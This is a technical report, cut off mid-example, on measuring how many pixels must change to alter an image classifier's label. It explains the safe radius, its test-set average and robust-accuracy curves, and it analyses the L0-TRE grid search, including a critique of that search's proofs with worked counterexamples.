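# Global robustness evaluation of image classifiers when an attacker may change a limited number of pixels

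## The safe radius in pixels and its average over a test set

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. Small, well-chosen changes to the picture can make it assign a different label. Global robustness evaluation with pixel counts measures how many pixels must be altered to change the label, first for a single picture and then on average over a set of test pictures. The attacker may set any pixels to any colour, up to a limited number of pixels. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) defined the average and built a search tool, L0-TRE, that computes lower and upper bounds on it. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2019) published a revised version at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, and renamed the tool DeepTRE.

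### Images, labels and margins

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A grey image has one number per pixel, 0 for black and 1 for white, and a colour image has three, for the strengths of red, green and blue. Most experiments on pixel changes use one of three collections. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. Classifiers usually take ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total.

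The network computes a score for each possible label. A final step commonly rescales the scores into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the network outputs the label with the highest confidence. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Confidence and margin can change by quite different amounts. Suppose three labels have confidences 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the first is correct. The margin, computed from the confidences, is 0.50. If an attacker changes the image so that the confidences become 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the correct label loses nearly half its confidence and the margin falls to 0.05, but the output is still correct. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly and that receives a different label as a result.

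### Counting what has changed

The L0 distance between two images is the number of places where they differ. It ignores the size of each difference, so a pixel that goes from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as one that goes from black to white. This count is a distance (the Hamming distance of coding theory), which is all that the definitions below require. It is often called the "L0 norm", but it is not a norm, because doubling every change would have to double a norm and leaves the count the same.

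The set of images an attacker can produce by changing a limited number of pixels is not convex. Suppose one image differs from the original only in its top left pixel and another differs only in its bottom right pixel. Both are within a budget of one pixel, but their halfway blend differs from the original in two pixels and exceeds the budget. The corresponding sets are convex for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, which measure how much values change. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives this difference as a reason why strong attacks that change few pixels take more optimisation steps to find than attacks in the other norms.

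For colour images, one must also specify whether a "place" is a pixel or a single colour value. An attacker who turns one grey pixel bright yellow changes one pixel but three colour values (red, green and blue). An attacker who alters only the red value in three separate pixels also changes three values, but in three pixels. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes, as does most work on pixel attacks. A budget of 120 pixels then permits up to 360 changed values, and Zhong and colleagues list 360 as the usual L0 budget on CIFAR-10. The two budgets are not interchangeable, however, because an attacker who can change any 360 values could alter 360 different pixels.

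A safe radius of r pixels loosely bounds the safe radius in colour values. Any r values lie in at most r pixels, so changing them is harmless. Some attack succeeds with r + 1 pixels, and it changes at most 3(r + 1) values. The radius in values is therefore between r and 3r + 2, or between 2 and 8 when r = 2.

Published work sometimes mixes counts of pixels with counts of colour values. Ruan and colleagues define their search over single components of the input, which for a colour image are colour values, yet they report results in pixels. Their appendix equates 57 pixels with about 5.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, which matches a total of 1,024 pixels rather than 3,072 colour values. The two counts are the same for the grey digits of MNIST, where each pixel has one value, but the difference can affect comparisons between attacks on colour images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*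 (2026), a study of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, scores every attack by changed pixels, including σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed values. Some of σ-zero's weak results there may come from this change of unit. From here on, counts are in pixels unless stated otherwise.

### The safe radius and its two conventions

The safe radius of an image is the largest number k such that changing k or fewer pixels never alters the classifier's label. If the smallest successful attack changes three pixels, the image's safe radius is 2.

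Ruan and colleagues reach the same idea through balls. The ball of radius d around an image collects all images within distance d of it, and the ball is safe if the classifier gives them all the label of the image at the centre. The maximum safe radius belongs to the largest safe ball. But "within distance d" has two readings, and the two versions of the paper take one each. In the 2018 version the ball contains the images at a distance strictly less than d. In the example, the ball of radius 3 then holds only images with zero, one or two changed pixels, so it is safe, and the maximum safe radius is 3. In the text of the IJCAI version the ball contains the images at a distance of at most d. The ball of radius 3 now includes the successful attack, and the largest safe whole number is 2. (The restriction to whole numbers is necessary. Both versions let d be any real number, and under the second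 reading 2.5, 2.9 and 2.99 are all safe while 3 is not, so that no largest safe radius exists.)

The algorithm is the same in both versions and follows the second reading. Once it finds that t changed pixels can alter the label and fewer cannot, it records a radius of t − 1. But both versions also define the robustness of a set of images as an optimisation problem, which is to minimise the average distance to images with different labels. The answer to that problem is the size of the attack, 3 in the example. Ruan and colleagues put the global robustness of a small digit classifier at 2.1, and it is unclear from the definitions alone whether this counts harmless pixels or the pixels of the smallest attack. The two counts differ by one pixel, which is about half of the reported value.

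From here on, this report uses the second convention, in whole numbers. The safe radius is the largest number of pixels that attackers can change, whichever pixels and values they choose, without changing the predicted class. The smallest successful attack changes one more pixel than that.

The safe radius usually can't be read directly off a network, so evaluations use bounds. A lower bound is a number of pixels for which there is a proof that no change alters the label. An upper bound comes from a successful attack. If changing five pixels alters the label, the safe radius is at most 4. Together with a proof for one pixel, this attack places the radius between 1 and 4. If the bounds are equal, the radius is known exactly. Ruan and colleagues use the attack size as the upper bound, so their upper bounds are one higher than under the convention used here.

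A failed attack does not raise the lower bound on the safe radius, because the search may have missed an attack that exists.

### From one image to a test set

Test-set global robustness is the mean of the safe radii. For N test images x₁, …, x_N with safe radii r(x₁), …, r(x_N) it equals

(r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(x_N)) / N.

Averaging the lower bounds on each image's radius gives a lower bound on the true mean, and averaging the upper bounds gives an upper bound. Each radius is a worst case over all changes to its own image, but the measure is an ordinary average of these radii, so a single image whose classification can be changed by altering one pixel barely affects it. The formula therefore doesn't match Ruan and colleagues' statement that the measure aims to capture the worst case among a set of inputs.

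The definition must also cover test images that the classifier gets wrong before any pixels are changed. Ruan and colleagues compare the network's label for a changed image with its label for the original, whether or not the original label was correct. If the network calls a photograph of a dog a cat, and still does so after any six pixels change, the image has a safe radius of at least 6 by this rule. The alternative is to set the radius of every misclassified image to zero. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) does this in its formula for *average certified radius*, a measure from related work on other norms, by multiplying the radius of each misclassified image by 0.

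The choice between the two rules matters more when accuracy is lower. The nine digit classifiers for which Ruan and colleagues evaluate global robustness have test accuracies between 97.75% and 99.41%, so the choice changes the mean very little. Their CIFAR-10 network, which they use to compare attacks, classifies only 78.3% of the test images correctly. If every image had a radius of 2 by the network's own label, the mean would be 2 under the first rule and about 1.57 under the second. From here on, misclassified images count as zero, except in figures from Ruan and colleagues, whose definition uses the network's own label. The zero rule also scores a misclassified image the same as a correctly classified image that a one-pixel change can overturn. Reporting the ordinary accuracy next to the mean restores this distinction.

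### Robust accuracy and the sum behind the mean

Most published evaluations fix a budget of k pixels instead of searching for the radius. Robust accuracy at k is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly however an attacker changes up to k pixels. At k = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as k grows.

The two measures are closely tied. An image with safe radius 3 survives budgets of one, two and three pixels and no larger one. If one writes down a 1 for every budget k = 1, 2, 3, … that the image survives and a 0 for every budget that it does not, the entries add up to 3, the safe radius. This works for any image, and misclassified images contribute zeros throughout. Now average over the test set. The average of the entries for budget k is the share of images with a radius of at least k, which is robust accuracy at k. Hence

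mean safe radius = robust accuracy at 1 + robust accuracy at 2 + robust accuracy at 3 + …,

and the sum stops at the number of pixels in the image. The mean safe radius is the area under the curve of robust accuracy. Under the own-label rule the identity still holds for the share of images whose label stays the same, but that share is no longer an accuracy.

Curves with different shapes can have the same area under them. Two classifiers might, for example, both label the same four test images correctly, but the first has safe radii of 0, 1, 1 and 6 on these images, while the second has a safe radius of 2 on all four.

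| Pixel budget k | Robust accuracy, radii 0, 1, 1, 6 | Robust accuracy, radii 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 25% | 0% |
| Sum = mean safe radius | 2 | 2 |

Both classifiers have a mean safe radius of 2 pixels. If an attacker may change two pixels, the first classifier keeps a quarter of its predictions and the second keeps all of them. If the attacker may change three, the second keeps none. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on how many pixels the attacker may change.

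Measured curves behave in much the same way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the share of CIFAR-10 images that survive sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of three attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. At k = 5, the share is 59.7% for a network trained against L2 changes and 44.3% for one trained against L-infinity changes. By k = 15, the gap has shrunk to 13.2% against 10.8%. At k = 20, on a larger sample, the L2 network trails under sparse-AutoAttack, 4.7% to 6.3%, but leads under the paper's new attack, 6.4% to 4.6%. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more images, so they cannot rank the two networks when they are this close together.

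The identity also shows that testing a few budgets may reveal little about the mean. The same study tests a network trained specifically against changes to few pixels. Under sparse-AutoAttack it keeps 72.9% of the images at k = 5, 59.2% at k = 10, 47.2% at k = 15 and 19.5% at k = 30. Since the true curve never rises, these four values limit the first thirty terms of the sum to a total of at most about 18 pixels. For the 19.5% of images that survive thirty pixels, the tests give no upper bound on the radius below the size of the image, so these images could in principle raise the mean by as much as another 194 pixels. Nobody expects radii that large, but the data do not exclude them. A mean safe radius therefore needs an upper bound for every image in the sample, including those that are hardest to attack.

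### Why an average radius can mislead

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "cat" never changes its label. On CIFAR-10, where one test image in ten shows a cat, its robust accuracy is 10% at every budget from 0 to 1,024 pixels. Summing these shares over budgets 1 to 1,024 gives a mean safe radius of 102.4 pixels, even with all misclassified images counted as zero. Under the own-label rule, the mean is 1,024, the maximum possible. Useful classifiers are likely to have much lower means under both rules.

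*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves a sharper result of this kind for the L2 norm. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guaranteed radius from the share of copies that receive the winning label. Sun and colleagues showed that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily large average radius if it classifies enough noisy copies. They also found that the training methods that had raised the average did so on easy images and made classifiers worse on hard images than plain training with noise. They recommend that evaluations of randomized smoothing stop using the average.

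Not all of this carries over to pixels. The number of pixels in the image caps the radius, so the average cannot grow without limit. Part of the bias in their setting also comes from the formula for the L2 radius, which rises very steeply for the easiest images. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% of the noisy copies lengthens the radius as much as one from 0% to 76%. A pixel count does not use such a formula. But averaging still lets a few images with large radii make up for many with a radius of zero. To remedy this, anyone who has computed the radii for a mean can, with little extra work, also publish the whole curve of robust accuracy, from which the mean can be calculated.

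### Sampling error

The test images are a sample, and a different sample would give a different mean. Ruan and colleagues treat the images as independent draws from a distribution that represents the task, so the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the radii divided by the square root of the number of images. If the radii had a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the standard error would be about 0.04 pixels for the 2,400 images on which they evaluate one of their digit classifiers, and about 0.45 pixels for the 20 images in their ImageNet experiments. The mean is less reliable when the distribution of radii has a long tail, because a single image with a radius of 500 pixels among 1,000 images adds half a pixel to the mean.

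Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not the gap between the bounds. A longer search on the same images narrows the gap, but the sampling error remains the same even if every radius in the sample is proved exact.

Small differences are easier to detect when both sides of a comparison use the same images. In one test on 1,000 images at k = 15, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* finds that sparse-AutoAttack leaves 10.8% unbroken and an early variant of the study's own attack leaves 9.5%. If the two figures had come from separate samples, the 1.3-point difference would have been well within chance, with a standard error of about 1.35 points. But the study compares the attacks only on the images where their results differ, of which its own attack broke 25 and sparse-AutoAttack broke 12. An exact McNemar test gives a probability of 0.047, which is the chance that 37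 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly. The same test can compare two classifiers. To compare mean radii, one takes the difference between the two radii on each image and computes the standard error from those differences.

### The other meaning of "global"

Ruan and colleagues use "global" to mean "over a test set", in contrast to the local robustness of one image. In a stricter sense, the word means a guarantee that covers every possible input, which this report calls whole-domain robustness. Even with exact radii for every test image, test-set global robustness guarantees nothing about an image outside the test set unless that image lies within the safe radius of a test image.

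## Bounding the safe radius by searching every small set of pixels

Averaging safe radii over a test set first requires bounds on the radius of each image. The most direct way to get a lower bound is brute force. If no single pixel can change the label, whatever value it takes, the safe radius is at least 1, and if no pair of pixels can, it is at least 2. In round t, L0-TRE, the search tool of Ruan and colleagues, examines every set of t pixels for all test images together. It then reuses the results to build an attack on each image, which gives an upper bound. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2019) released the code in *L0 TRE*, with a separate folder for each of five applications.

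### Subspaces and sensitivity

Take an image x₀ with n pixels and choose a set of t of them. The subspace for this set contains every image that agrees with x₀ on all other pixels and has any legal values on the chosen ones. For one grey pixel, the subspace is a line of images that runs from the version where that pixel is black to the version where it is white. For two grey pixels it is a square. An image has

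C(n, t) = n! / (t! (n − t)!)

subspaces of t pixels. Together they contain every image that an attacker with a budget of t pixels can produce, including those with fewer than t changes, because a chosen pixel may also keep its original value.

The tool looks in each subspace for the image that does the most damage. Let j be the label that the network gives to x₀, and let c_j(x) be the network's confidence in that label for an image x. The subspace sensitivity is the largest possible fall in this confidence:

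S = c_j(x₀) − (the lowest value of c_j(x) for any x in the subspace).

If the network is 0.90 confident in its label and the lowest confidence that any setting of the chosen pixels gives is 0.62, the sensitivity is 0.28. The sensitivity cannot be negative, because x₀ belongs to the subspace. It does not depend on which other label gains confidence. Misclassified images go through the same search as the rest.

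Finding the lowest confidence is a separate optimisation problem for every subspace of every image. For 20 MNIST digits and t = 1, Ruan and colleagues count 784 × 20 = 15,680 such problems. Gradient descent from x₀ can get stuck in a local minimum, because a network's confidence is not a convex function of the pixel values. That is acceptable in an attack, but a proof that changing t pixels is harmless requires the lowest value in the whole subspace.

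### A grid of values and one batched call

The tool therefore tries a fixed grid of values. The user chooses a spacing ε, each pixel in the set takes 1/ε values, and the network evaluates every combination, which makes (1/ε)^t altered images per subspace. In the main experiments on digits, Ruan and colleagues set ε to 0.25, so each pixel takes four values, and a subspace of one, two or three pixels needs 4, 16 or 64 images. The tool then uses the lowest confidence on the grid in place of the lowest confidence in the subspace.

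Their convergence proof assumes that every number between 0 and 1 lies within ε/2 of a sampled value. With four samples, the only values that achieve this are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the midpoints of four equal intervals. This grid leaves out pure black and pure white, the most extreme changes an attacker can make. A grid with the same spacing that included both would need five values. An attack could also lie between two grid points. Whether the proof rules this out depends on how fast the network's confidence can change, which the next section covers.

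The grid may also omit the original pixel value. If a pixel is black and every lighter shade raises the network's confidence in its label, the lowest sampled confidence exceeds the original, so the computed sensitivity is slightly negative although the true value is 0. This does little harm, since such a subspace goes to the bottom of the ranking.

Other experiments use coarser grids. For a comparison of seven digit classifiers and for the ImageNet networks, ε is 0.3, so the number of values per pixel (1/0.3 ≈ 3.33) has to be rounded. For the comparison with other attacks, ε is 0.5, which leaves two values per pixel. Coarse grids are less of a problem for upper bounds than for lower bounds. Any grid image that changes the label is a genuine attack, however few values the tool tried, but a lower bound assumes that the grid missed no such image.

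These evaluations are independent, so they suit a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that applies the same operation to many inputs at once. The tool arranges the altered images in a tensor, an array with several axes. One axis holds the n pixel values of an image, and the others run over the grid points, the p test images and the k = C(n, t) subspaces. The tool "unfolds" the tensor into a matrix with n rows and (1/ε)^t × p × k columns, one for each altered image, and the network processes the whole matrix in one call. The tool then "folds" the resulting confidences into an array with axes for grid points, test images and subspaces. The minimum over the grid points is the lowest confidence for each subspace of each image, and subtracting it from the original confidence gives the sensitivity. The tool also keeps the altered image behind each minimum and sorts the subspaces of each test image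 by sensitivity, largest first.

Ruan and colleagues say that this computation needs only one query to the network, by which they mean one batched call that can contain millions of images. For the 20 digits at t = 1 and ε = 0.25, the call contains 62,720 images. At t = 2, a single 28 by 28 image already produces a matrix of 784 rows and about 4.9 million columns. At four bytes per number, the matrix takes up roughly 15.4 gigabytes, nearly all the main memory of the 16-gigabyte PC they used, so in practice the call has to be split into smaller ones, which doesn't affect the result. But their count of one query isn't comparable to the query counts of attacks, which usually include every image that the network evaluates.

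### The lower bound

The lower bound for an image comes from the subspace at the top of its list. The tool checks the label of the altered image with the largest fall in confidence.

If the label has changed, t pixels are enough for an attack. The previous round showed that t − 1 pixels are not, so the safe radius is t − 1. The tool records this value and runs no further rounds for the image. If the label has not changed, the tool raises the lower bound to t, on the reasoning that if the largest fall in confidence does not change the label, no smaller fall can. This is correct with two labels, because the label changes exactly when the original label's confidence drops below 0.5. With three or more labels, the outcome also depends on how the remaining confidence is divided among the other labels, so the argument needs closer inspection. The check requires no extra network evaluation, because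 the batched call has already computed the image's scores.

### The upper bound and its tightening

If the top-ranked change leaves the label intact, the tool keeps that change and adds the one from the second subspace on the list, then the one from the third, and so on. The first combination that changes the label is an attack. At t = 1, combining the first i changes alters i pixels. At t = 2, each new pair adds at most two pixels and often fewer, because pairs near the top of the list tend to share a very sensitive pixel.

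To use the GPU well, the tool builds all these combinations in advance and evaluates them in a second batched call. For each test image, it then picks the earliest combination that the network labels differently. The second call adds one evaluation per subspace, which for a 28 by 28 image at t = 1 means 784 on top of the 3,136 for the grid.

Ruan and colleagues describe the intended result of combining changes as the first i changes applied together, but their formula is less clear. It removes whatever the accumulated changes and the new change have in common, then merges the remainders. At t = 1, different subspaces never share a pixel, so the merge just adds the new change. At t = 2, they can share one. If the pairs {A, B} and {A, C} both set pixel A to 0.875, the formula, read literally, deletes the change to A and alters only B and C. If the pairs set A to different values, the formula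 does not determine which value stays. An implementation therefore needs a rule for repeated pixels, such as keeping the higher-ranked change. The choice of rule can affect how tight the upper bound is but not whether it is valid, because the network evaluates the finished image.

Combining changes in this order doesn't necessarily produce the smallest attack, because the ranking measures the effect of each subspace on its own. Two changes that each have a large effect may do little more together than one does alone. The list may also contain no attack. For a classifier that labels every image "cat", the upper bound stays at the number of pixels in the image.

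The tightening step removes unnecessary changes from an attack. It restores changed pixels to their original values and checks the label again. If the label still differs from the original, the step drops those changes from the attack. In their proofs, Ruan and colleagues assume "exhaustive tightening", which in the worst case means trying every subset of the changed pixels, or about a million subsets for a 20-pixel attack. Restoring one pixel at a time takes only 20 evaluations for a first pass, but it can end with an attack where restoring any single pixel brings back the original label, even though two could be restored together without doing so.

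The formal definition of tightening does not match this description. It fixes the part where the original and attacked images differ and varies the part they share. This may find other images with a different label, but it does not remove any changes from the attack. The proofs do remove changes, and the argument that the upper bound never rises from one round to the next depends on this. Keeping the smallest attack found so far would be a simpler way to ensure that the bound never rises.

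If the tightened attack changes m pixels, the upper bound is m − 1, or m in the convention of Ruan and colleagues.

### Stopping after any round

After each round, every image has a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The tool estimates the safe radius as the midpoint, (l + u)/2. If both bounds are correct, the estimate is off by at most half the distance between them, (u − l)/2. For a test set, the tool averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, then applies the same formulas. Ruan and colleagues call the method "anytime" because a user can interrupt it and still receive an estimate with an error bound.

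The midpoint is only a convention, since nothing in the search makes the true radius more likely to lie there than elsewhere between the bounds. An image with bounds of 1 and 25 pixels contributes 13 to the average estimate, but its true radius may well be 1, because the upper bound means only that the tool has not yet found a smaller attack. A few such images can raise the estimate for the whole test set considerably, and the half-width then shows how far off it could be.

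For a fixed budget of k pixels, exact radii are often unnecessary, since the bounds leave only images with l < k ≤ u undecided. Robust accuracy at k on a test set is at least the share of images that are classified correctly and have l ≥ k, and at most the share that are classified correctly and have u ≥ k.

If the bounds still differ, the tool increases t by one and repeats the steps with larger sets of pixels, but only for images whose radius it does not yet know. Passing the next test raises an image's lower bound by exactly one pixel. The upper bound can fall by much more, because the larger subspaces capture interactions between pixels. In round 1 the tool chooses the most damaging value for each pixel separately, while in round 2 it chooses the values of two pixels jointly.

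### A four-pixel example

Suppose a network labels images either "7" or "1". It labels a grey image with four pixels, A, B, C and D, as "7" with confidence 0.90. The label changes to "1" when this confidence drops below 0.50. All confidences here are invented.

With ε = 0.25, round 1 evaluates four values for each of the four pixels, or 16 images. The tool then sorts the pixels by sensitivity and combines their most damaging changes, starting with the most sensitive pixel.

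| Pixel | Lowest confidence when only this pixel changes | Sensitivity | Confidence when this change joins those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The top-ranked change, to pixel A, leaves a confidence of 0.62. The label is still "7", and the lower bound becomes 1.

For the upper bound, the tool reads down the last column. The effects of A and B overlap, so changing both lowers the confidence only to 0.58. If their separate falls added up, the confidence would drop to 0.42 and the label would change. The label does change once all four pixels have changed, so the upper bound is 3. The estimate at this point is 2 pixels with a possible error of 1.

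Tightening now restores one pixel at a time. With A back at its original value, the other three changes leave a confidence of 0.66. The label returns to "7", so the attack needs A. With B restored instead, the confidence is 0.38. The label is still "1", so B's change was unnecessary and even worked against the attack. From the remaining three changes, restoring A gives 0.76, restoring C gives 0.55 and restoring D gives 0.57. Each of these brings the "7" back, and the attack stays at three pixels. The upper bound falls to 2, and the estimate is now 1.5 with a possible error of 0.5. (In the units of Ruan and colleagues, the bounds are 1 and 3, and the estimate is 2 with a possible error of 1.)

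The bounds still differ, so the tool moves to t = 2. Six pairs of pixels, each with 16 combinations of values, give 96 images.

| Pair | Lowest confidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| B, C | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| A, D | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| A, C | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| A, B | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| B, D | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| C, D | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Changing the top pair of pixels lowers the confidence to 0.34 and flips the label. No single-pixel change flips it, so the safe radius is exactly 1.

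Round 1 could not find this attack because it combined B and C at the values that do the most damage when each changes alone, which are 0.875 for both. When B and C change together, they do the most damage with B at 0.875 and C at 0.125. The smallest attack does not include A, the most sensitive single pixel.

### What each round costs

Round t of the grid search takes C(n, t) × (1/ε)^t evaluations per image. The counts below are for ε = 0.25 and the two sizes of digit image that Ruan and colleagues use, the standard 28 by 28 pixels and a reduced 14 by 14.

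| Image | t | Sets of t pixels | Grid points per set | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 1 | 196 | 4 | 784 |
| 14 × 14 | 2 | 19,110 | 16 | 305,760 |
| 14 × 14 | 3 | 1,235,780 | 64 | 79,089,920 |
| 28 × 28 | 1 | 784 | 4 | 3,136 |
| 28 × 28 | 2 | 306,936 | 16 | 4,910,976 |
| 28 × 28 | 3 | 80,007,984 | 64 | 5,120,510,976 |

Going from t to t + 1 multiplies the number of evaluations by (1/ε)(n − t)/(t + 1). For a 784-pixel image, the second round needs 1,566 times as many evaluations as the first, and the third about 1,043 times as many as the second. A computer that evaluates 100,000 images per second would finish the first round for one image in about 0.03 seconds, the second in 49 seconds, and the third in 14 hours. A fourth round, with about 4 trillion evaluations, would take about 15 months.

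A finer grid also requires more evaluations. Halving ε to 0.125 doubles the values per pixel, so the number of evaluations doubles at t = 1 and grows eightfold at t = 3, to about 41 billion for a 784-pixel image.

Because these numbers quickly become unmanageable, Ruan and colleagues go only up to t = 3 on 5,300 of the reduced digits, t = 2 on 2,400 full-size digits, and t = 1 on 20 ImageNet photographs. The second round on the full-size digits would have taken almost 12 billion evaluations if every image had needed it, but images whose radius is known after the first round can skip it.

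Colour images need more evaluations, and how many more depends on whether the search counts whole pixels or single colour values. A colour pixel has three values, so at ε = 0.25 a single pixel has 4³ = 64 grid points and a pair has 4,096. A CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels then needs 65,536 evaluations at t = 1 and about 2.1 billion at t = 2. Ruan and colleagues search over single colour values, which needs only 12,288 and about 75 million evaluations but bounds the radius in colour values rather than pixels.

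Ruan and colleagues also add up the number of images visited in every round from t = 1 to t = n and get (1 + 1/ε)^n. Each pixel in a visited image has either its original value or one of 1/ε grid values, which makes 1 + 1/ε options per pixel. (The exact total is 1 lower, because no round visits the original image.) For a 784-pixel image at ε = 0.25 the total is 5⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁵⁴⁸. The search always finishes in principle, but it is only practical for images whose safe radius is very small, because the tool can stop as soon as it finds that t pixels suffice.

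When speed matters more, Ruan and colleagues suggest sampling subspaces at random instead of searching them all. This can still give upper bounds, but no lower bounds.

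## What the exhaustive search proves and what it measured

A round of the search yields a lower bound only if the check at its end is a proof. Ruan and colleagues give five theorems to support this check and the rest of their method. The theorem on lower bounds has two gaps, and there is a counterexample to the one on upper bounds. Computing the safe radius is NP-hard, as they claim, but not for the reason they give.

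These objections and the examples behind them are this report's own analysis. A brief search found no published comment on the proofs, though a longer one might. Later papers on the same problem do not settle the matter. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for few-pixel attacks and does not include L0-TRE among its 74 references. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), which describes an earlier verifier, builds on work other than L0-TRE.

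### The error that the grid leaves

Theorem 1 equates the largest fall in confidence anywhere in a subspace with the largest fall on the grid. The two are equal only if the grid happens to contain a point where the confidence is lowest. Theorem 2 supplies an error term for all other cases. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Every image in a subspace has a grid point within ε/2 of it in each pixel, so

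lowest confidence on the grid − lowest confidence in the subspace ≤ K · ε/2.

Here K is the constant for the L-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. If K is instead the constant for the L2 norm, the right-hand side becomes K · √t · ε/2 for a subspace of t pixels.

Ruan and colleagues state the theorem for an unspecified norm. The theorem does not help with the L0 distance, because moving a pixel to the nearest grid value counts as one whole change however fine the grid is. With the L-infinity norm and ε = 0.25, the error is at most K/8, where K is the Lipschitz constant. If K is 8 or more, the theorem permits an error of 1, the full range of a confidence value. Ruan and colleagues do not report the Lipschitz constant for any of their networks.

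The lower-bound test does not account for this error. It checks only the label of the worst image on the grid and treats the rest of the subspace as safe. Suppose a network with two labels is 0.90 confident about an image, and its confidence falls linearly as one black pixel gets lighter. At 0.875, the highest value on the grid that the theorem requires, the confidence is 0.52 and the label is unchanged. At 1, pure white, the confidence is about 0.47 and the label has changed. If no other pixel has a larger effect, the tool raises the lower bound to 1 although the safe radius is 0. K is only about 0.43 in this example, so the problem can also affect networks whose output changes gradually.

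The four-pixel example in the previous section needs the same condition. Its lowest confidence after a single change is 0.62. This proves one pixel harmless only if 0.62 − K/8 exceeds 0.50, which requires K to be less than 0.96.

Ruan and colleagues write that the guarantees of two earlier search tools, SafeCV and DeepGame, depend on a minimum confidence gap for Lipschitz networks. Their own guarantee for lower bounds has no such condition.

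### When the largest fall in confidence is harmless

Theorem 3 guarantees that if the tool outputs a lower bound of l, changing l or fewer pixels cannot alter the label. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attack on at most l pixels exists. It lies in some subspace of l pixels, and the sensitivity of that subspace is at least the drop in confidence the attack causes. The subspace at the top of the list is at least as sensitive. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the image at the top of the list must also have a different label, which contradicts the result of the test the tool has just run.

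The last step is valid for two labels but not for three. Suppose a network gives an image label A, and two of the image's pixels have the following effects. The last column shows label A's margin.

| Image | A | B | C | Fall in A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – | 0.84 |
| First pixel changed | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Second pixel changed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

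Changing the first pixel lowers the confidence in A more, so that pixel comes first in the list. The label stays A because B and C share the lost confidence equally, so the tool sets the lower bound to 1. But changing the second pixel alone changes the label to B, so the safe radius is 0. A finer grid would not help, since both images may already lie exactly on grid points.

The same thing can happen inside a single subspace. If the two altered images in the table came from two values of the same pixel, the tool would keep only the first, because the network's confidence in A is lower for that image. It would discard the second, a successful attack that the network had already evaluated.

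This error can occur only when the lowest confidence on the grid is between 1/m and 0.5, where m is the number of labels. If it is above 0.5, no other label can have higher confidence than the original one at any grid point, and if it is below 1/m, some other label must. The range is 0.1 to 0.5 for ten labels and 0.001 to 0.5 for the thousand labels of ImageNet. We don't know how many of the published lower bounds depend on values in this range.

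An error of this kind can also look like a correct result. In the example, the upper-bound step adds the second pixel's change to the first, and the label becomes B if the combined scores are, say, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. Tightening then restores the first pixel, leaving an attack that changes only the second. The lower bound is now 1 and the upper bound 0 in the convention used here, which is plainly impossible, but in the units of Ruan and colleagues both bounds equal 1, so the search appears to have found the exact answer.

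Ranking by margin instead of confidence closes this gap. The second pixel then comes first, with a margin of −0.10, and the tool finds the attack without extra network evaluations. Deng and colleagues define safety as the original label's score exceeding every other score for every image the attacker can produce.

The test is sound if it also allows for the grid error. Let μ be the lowest margin on the grid over all subspaces of t pixels, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the margin in the L-infinity norm. Any image with at most t changed pixels lies within ε/2 of a grid point in the same subspace, so its margin is at least μ − L · ε/2. If μ is greater than L · ε/2, every such margin is positive, so changing up to t pixels cannot change the predicted class.

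This test can take a lot of computation. With L = 10 and a lowest margin of 0.05, the spacing must be below 0.01, so each pixel needs slightly more than 100 values. At t = 2, a 28 by 28 image would need over 3 billion evaluations instead of 4.9 million. The test also requires a proven value for L, and a loose value makes the grid even finer.

### An upper bound that rises

Theorem 4 states that the upper bounds never rise from one round to the next and eventually reach the safe radius. To prove the first part, Ruan and colleagues compare two subspaces in the later round and infer that the one with the larger fall in confidence leads to an attack that changes no more pixels than the other's. But their definitions don't link the fall in confidence to the number of pixels an attack needs. A change that greatly lowers confidence may leave the label intact and need several more changes to become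 an attack.

A network with two labels and seven relevant pixels shows how the bound can rise. It starts with a confidence of 0.90. Changing pixel A, B or C lowers the confidence by 0.15 each, and these effects add up. Changing D, E, F or G alone lowers it by only 0.01, but changing D and E together lowers it by 0.35, and changing F and G together lowers it by 0.34. The effects of these two pairs also add up.

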